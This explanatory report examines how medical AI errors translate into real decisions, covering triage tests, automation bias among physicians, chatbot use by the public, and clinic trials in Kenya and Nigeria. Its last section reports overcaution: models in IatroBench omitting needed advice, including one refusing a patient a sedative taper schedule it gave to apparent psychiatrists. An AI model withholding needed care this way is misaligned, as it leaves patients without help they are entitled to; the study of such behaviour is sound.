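The product has also changed since. *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reported in June that ChatGPT's free default model had become about as good as OpenAI's most advanced models on the company's own health tests. *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) announced the product's release to US users on July 23. No one appears to have published a retest of ChatGPT Health on the original vignettes, so it is unknown whether it still makes these errors.

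Tests of other chatbots have found lower miss rates. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which used questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged 8, and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 11. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* found under-triage in 23 of 415 answers about psychiatric emergencies (5.5%, 95% CI 1.8% to 15.9%). As in the original study, every miss was one triage level too low. These tests cover different patients, so they do not show that ChatGPT Health has improved.

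### What a decisive test would need

The psychiatric study corrects some of the original's weaknesses. It had 28 different emergencies instead of two, and 50 clinicians rated the cases independently. By their ratings, the miss rate was 8.1%. The study also included a version without the urgency scale, in which the chatbots gave their advice in a sentence. But each patient's message, typically more than 500 words long, contained all the relevant facts, so the chatbots did not have to find anything out.

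A decisive test would use the current version of ChatGPT Health itself and cover many more kinds of emergency, including both textbook cases and ones still developing. Each emergency would need to be paired with a similar case that could safely wait, such as a milder asthma attack that responds to the inhaler. Otherwise, a product could score well by telling everyone who wheezes to go to hospital. Emergency physicians with no part in the study should decide how urgent each case is before seeing any answers, and the urgency scale should include an option for care within hours.

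The product should also be free to ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose writing the patient's replies in advance, so that every model that asks gets the same facts. At the end of each conversation, the researchers could also request a letter, and have clinicians label the preceding advice without seeing that letter. If the product chose C but had advised going to hospital immediately, the forced choice would have caused the error. If the product had asked about the patient's breathing and still recommended waiting until the next day, the original warning would hold even without the artificial prompt.

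## What happens to the errors when people act on the answer

A model's confusion matrix counts its labels, but care depends on what the clinician or patient decides after reading the model's answer. Measuring errors in those decisions requires a second table that compares the final decision, instead of the model's label, with the patient's true condition. A false negative in this table is an ill patient whom the decision-maker treated as healthy, whatever the model's label was.

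### Combining two readers

In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 emergency patients have sepsis, and the model misses 10 of them and raises 90 false alarms. Suppose a doctor working alone would miss 20 and also raise 90 false alarms. If the doctor acts whenever either of them labels a patient positive, the only sepsis cases missed are those they both overlook. Acting only when both labels are positive instead limits the false alarms to those they share.

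When the two make their errors independently, these formulas apply (M is the model and D the doctor):

| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Act if either is positive | 1 − (1 − Se of M) × (1 − Se of D) | Sp of M × Sp of D |
| Act only if both are positive | Se of M × Se of D | 1 − (1 − Sp of M) × (1 − Sp of D) |

The doctor then overlooks 2 of the model's 10 misses and repeats 9 of its 90 false alarms. But if both rely on a chart with a wrongly recorded blood pressure, they will tend to be wrong about the same patients. Suppose that they share 8 misses and 45 false alarms, while each one's totals stay the same:

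| Decision | Misses, independent errors | False alarms, independent errors | Misses, shared errors | False alarms, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 20 | 90 | 20 | 90 |
| Model alone | 10 | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| Act if either is positive | 2 | 171 | 8 | 135 |
| Act only if both are positive | 28 | 9 | 22 | 45 |

The doctor can catch eight of the model's ten misses if their errors are independent, but only two if their errors are shared. With independent errors, acting when either the doctor or the model makes a positive diagnosis is better than requiring both to do so if a miss is worse than about six false alarms.

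Few doctors follow either rule strictly. They form an opinion, read the model's answer and sometimes change their minds. The number of misses is then

final misses = S + (1 − a) × D + b × M

where S is the number of ill patients both would miss, D the number only the doctor would miss and M the number only the model misses. The doctor adopts a share a of the model's correct warnings and a share b of its false reassurances. Acting on either label means that a is 1 and b is 0, while a doctor who copies the model has both at 1. The same formula gives the false alarms when applied to healthy patients. A model helps most if its users adopt good advice and reject bad advice, so that a is high and b is low.

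### How often doctors catch a wrong answer

People who worry about a model's errors are often told that a human will catch them. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Forty-six physicians in dermatology made 736 decisions on multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing an answer from CORA, a system that looks up medical literature and cites it. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they changed 110 answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

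The physicians adopted CORA's answer in 64.3% of the cases where it was right and they had been wrong. When they had been right and CORA was wrong, they gave up their own answer 35.4% of the time. The published counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The physicians were right in 48 of those 92 before they saw its answer and in only 31, about a third, afterward.

The physicians also tended to make errors on the same decisions as CORA. Working alone, they were right in 73% of the decisions CORA got right but in 52% of those it got wrong. If the doctor in the sepsis example adopted advice at the rates Chanda and colleagues found, there would be 11 misses and 67 false alarms with the doctor's errors independent of the model's, or 13 and 77 with overlapping errors. Both results are better than the doctor's alone but include more misses than the model's ten. The rates may differ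 for real patients, and the study did not separate misses from false alarms.

Citations seemed to make CORA's wrong answers more persuasive. Physicians who already had the right answer kept it in 8 of 23 cases when they thought a citation supported CORA's wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought none did. The researchers did not assign the citations at random, so some physicians may have judged a citation supportive because the answer had already convinced them.

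Qazi and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in which 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six written cases. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered recommendations, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% CI 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was correct 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

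These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If the physicians did as well on those as the other group, they were still right about roughly 62% of the cases with faulty advice. The trial shows that faulty advice is worse than good advice, but it had no group without AI, so it can't show whether faulty advice is worse than none.

How many right answers people abandon also depends on how often the advice is wrong. Results varied between two studies of programs that read tissue images. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts judged whether a percentage of tumor cells was above or below 25%. Across 560 assessments, the program's advice led them to correct 29 wrong judgments but overturn 38 right ones. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the program was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations, and just 12 met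 the study's strict definition of harm from adopting the program's error.

Even when doctors improve with a model, they often do no better than the model alone. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, summarizes three randomized trials in which doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI by itself. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, describes a review of 52 clinical studies that reached a similar conclusion. It attributes this partly to the fact that experts tend to override a program even when they know it is more accurate. Overriding the program lowers a in the formula, whereas trusting it too much raises b.

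### When the public uses a chatbot

Patients know less medicine than doctors, so they are less able to judge an answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 UK adults one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants listed possible causes of the symptoms and chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally use at home.

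| Stage | Answers naming a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Chatbot alone, given the whole scenario | 90.8% to 99.2% |
| Chatbot, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% to 73.2% |
| Participant, after the conversation | below 34.5% |

Participants without a chatbot had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. The chatbots alone chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time on average, while their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group. All four groups tended to underestimate the urgency, so using a chatbot did not prevent under-triage.

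Correct diagnoses were lost at two points. First, the chatbots often lacked information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out relevant details, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of these. Second, about half of the chatbots' correct suggestions did not reach the participants' final answers. The chatbots mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, compared with 38.7% of the conditions that participants listed, so participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

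The chatbots date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were also paid £2.25 to act out somebody else's illness, whereas people with real symptoms know more about them and have more reason to persist. Still, tests with simulated patients can't replace tests with people. When a language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, which was a misleadingly good result.

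### Results from clinics in Kenya and Nigeria

Penda Health, a company with clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult to check a patient's record as the clinician fills it in. The tool shows a green, yellow or red signal, and the clinician must open a red alert before continuing. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covered 39,849 visits and compared clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who didn't. Physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. The researchers came mainly from Penda and OpenAI, which makes the model behind the tool.

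A randomized trial in the same clinics found no clear benefit to patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds ratio was 0.77 in the tool's favor (95% CI 0.55 to 1.08). The result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Reviewers again rated the AI group's notes more highly, and the odds that they judged a diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high in that group.

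A study in Nigeria suggests why notes can improve more than care. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had health workers at two clinics in Kano write a plan for each of 660 patients and revise it after feedback from a language model. A physician then examined and treated the same patient and later judged both plans. In 491 of the visits, after the researchers fixed a labeling error, the physician did not know which plan was which. The team also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anemia to patients with relevant symptoms.

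The health workers changed their diagnoses for 41% of patients and their prescriptions for 54%. Academic physicians who read only the notes preferred the revised plans. But the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, and the health workers did not detect significantly more of the three conditions after revising their plans. The model's recommendations were about as likely to move a plan's tests and prescriptions away from the physician's as toward them. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations and chose the helpful ones only slightly more often than chance, so a and b in the formula were nearly equal. The reviews of notes in Kenya may therefore overstate the benefit, since a note can be well reasoned but wrong about the patient.

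### Whether a false alarm is easier to correct than a miss

People who worry most about false negatives often argue that they are less likely to be caught than false positives. A doctor will usually order another test after a positive label before doing anything irreversible, but nobody looks further after a negative one unless the patient gets worse.

In the sepsis example, suppose every patient the model labels positive has a second test, with a sensitivity and specificity of 90% and errors independent of the model's. The false alarms fall from 90 to 9. But the misses rise from 10 to 19, because the 10 patients the model missed never have the second test, and the test wrongly clears 9 of the 90 patients the model detected. A test given only after a positive label can remove false alarms but can't find patients the model missed, so the model should have a low threshold for labeling patients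 positive where the second test is cheap and safe.

The Nigerian results partly support the argument. The model's feedback led health workers to plan extra tests for urinary tract infection and anemia in patients who turned out not to have those conditions. Each false alarm would have led to an unnecessary test, and the result would have corrected the error.

In the Kenyan data, clinicians did not always respond correctly to a visible warning or a visible mistake. In the randomized trial, a panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice in 918 as safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 195 cases and ignored it in 232, and the panel considered 716 of their 1,000 decisions unjustified. Penda had found in early testing that clinicians may start to ignore alerts if there are too many, so false alarms can indirectly cause misses.

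Clinicians also accept harmful advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,469 records from 2024, when the clinics used an earlier version of the tool. The tool gave actively harmful advice in 115 of them. Of these recommendations, 67 (58%) appeared in the final record, although clinicians changed their notes in only 38% of all visits. But the tool fully removed a risk in the clinician's own notes in 118 visits.

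None of these studies tests the argument directly. Researchers could test it by planting equal numbers of false alarms and false reassurances in a model's advice, then counting how many of each remain in the final decisions.

### Omissions in advice to doctors

A doctor can question a wrong drug in an answer, but if the answer omits a test the patient needs, it contains nothing to prompt the doctor to ask about it. If the target condition is "this patient needs this test", omitting a needed test is a false negative, and recommending an unneeded one is a false positive.

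Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, measured both errors with 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Three physicians judged whether each of 4,249 possible actions was appropriate and how much harm an error could do. An error counted as severe only if all three rated it so. The latest version, from 2026, covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering.

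Following the advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst system was safer than inaction. But a doctor who gets no answer from a specialist or a model still makes a plan for the patient, so that plan is a more realistic comparison.

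The share due to omissions may be somewhat inflated. The judge model often counted an action as missing if the answer implied it without stating it, and many omissions concerned counseling or follow-up, which a doctor might provide without a reminder. The main score weights mild, moderate and severe errors at 1, 8 and 24. The researchers chose these weights because the rankings were stable with them, not because a severe error does 24 times as much harm as a mild one.

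Wu and colleagues also ran a randomized study of 101 US physicians. Each wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. The physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI, but lower than many AI systems alone. Some never consulted the model, and the rest averaged only 1.8 messages per case. They often left out appropriate recommendations the model had given them.

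If the physicians had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than either did alone. This is equivalent to acting when either reader is positive, and it works because the physicians and the model tended to overlook different things. Two different models also tend to overlook different things, though to a lesser extent. A model that reviewed another model's answer scored 2.6 percentage points higher than one that reviewed its own.

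### Omissions in advice to patients

Developers train models to avoid giving dangerous advice, which could make them withhold advice that a patient needs. Gringras (2026), in *IatroBench*, scored six models separately for harm from what they left out (omission) and from what they got wrong (commission). Because the two scales have different lengths, the last column converts each score to a share of its maximum:

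| Model | Omission (0 to 4) | Commission (0 to 3) | Omission and commission, share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.28 | 0.60 | 57% and 20% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.13 | 0.09 | 28% and 3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.87 | 0.27 | 22% and 9% |
| Mistral Large | 0.86 | 0.61 | 22% and 20% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.85 | 0.48 | 21% and 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.16 | 20% and 5% |

All six models did more harm by omission than by commission, though for Mistral Large the difference almost disappears after conversion. GPT-5.2's omission score includes 18 empty replies and falls to 0.64 without them. GPT-5.2 would rank as the safest model on a test that scored only commission.

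The gap does not describe ordinary health questions. Apart from six controls, Gringras wrote the 60 scenarios to create a conflict between caution and good care, and kept only those that triggered caution in at least four models in early tests. The size of the gap also depends on which model judges the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the scores in the table, including those for its own answers. A second judge, Gemini 3 Flash, found no harm from omission in 87% of the answers in which Claude had found some.

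Some omissions depended on who seemed to be asking. In one scenario, a patient has ten days of the sedative alprazolam left and cannot see a psychiatrist for six weeks. Stopping the drug suddenly can cause seizures. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose, but gave one every time the question appeared to come from a psychiatrist. Across five models and eight such pairs of questions, answers to patients included 68.9% of the necessary steps that conflicted with the models' caution, while answers to doctors included 82.0%. Answers to patients included 71.2% of the other necessary steps, close to the 72.9% in answers to doctors. The paired questions also differed in wording and some clinical details, so the asker's apparent profession may not explain the whole difference.
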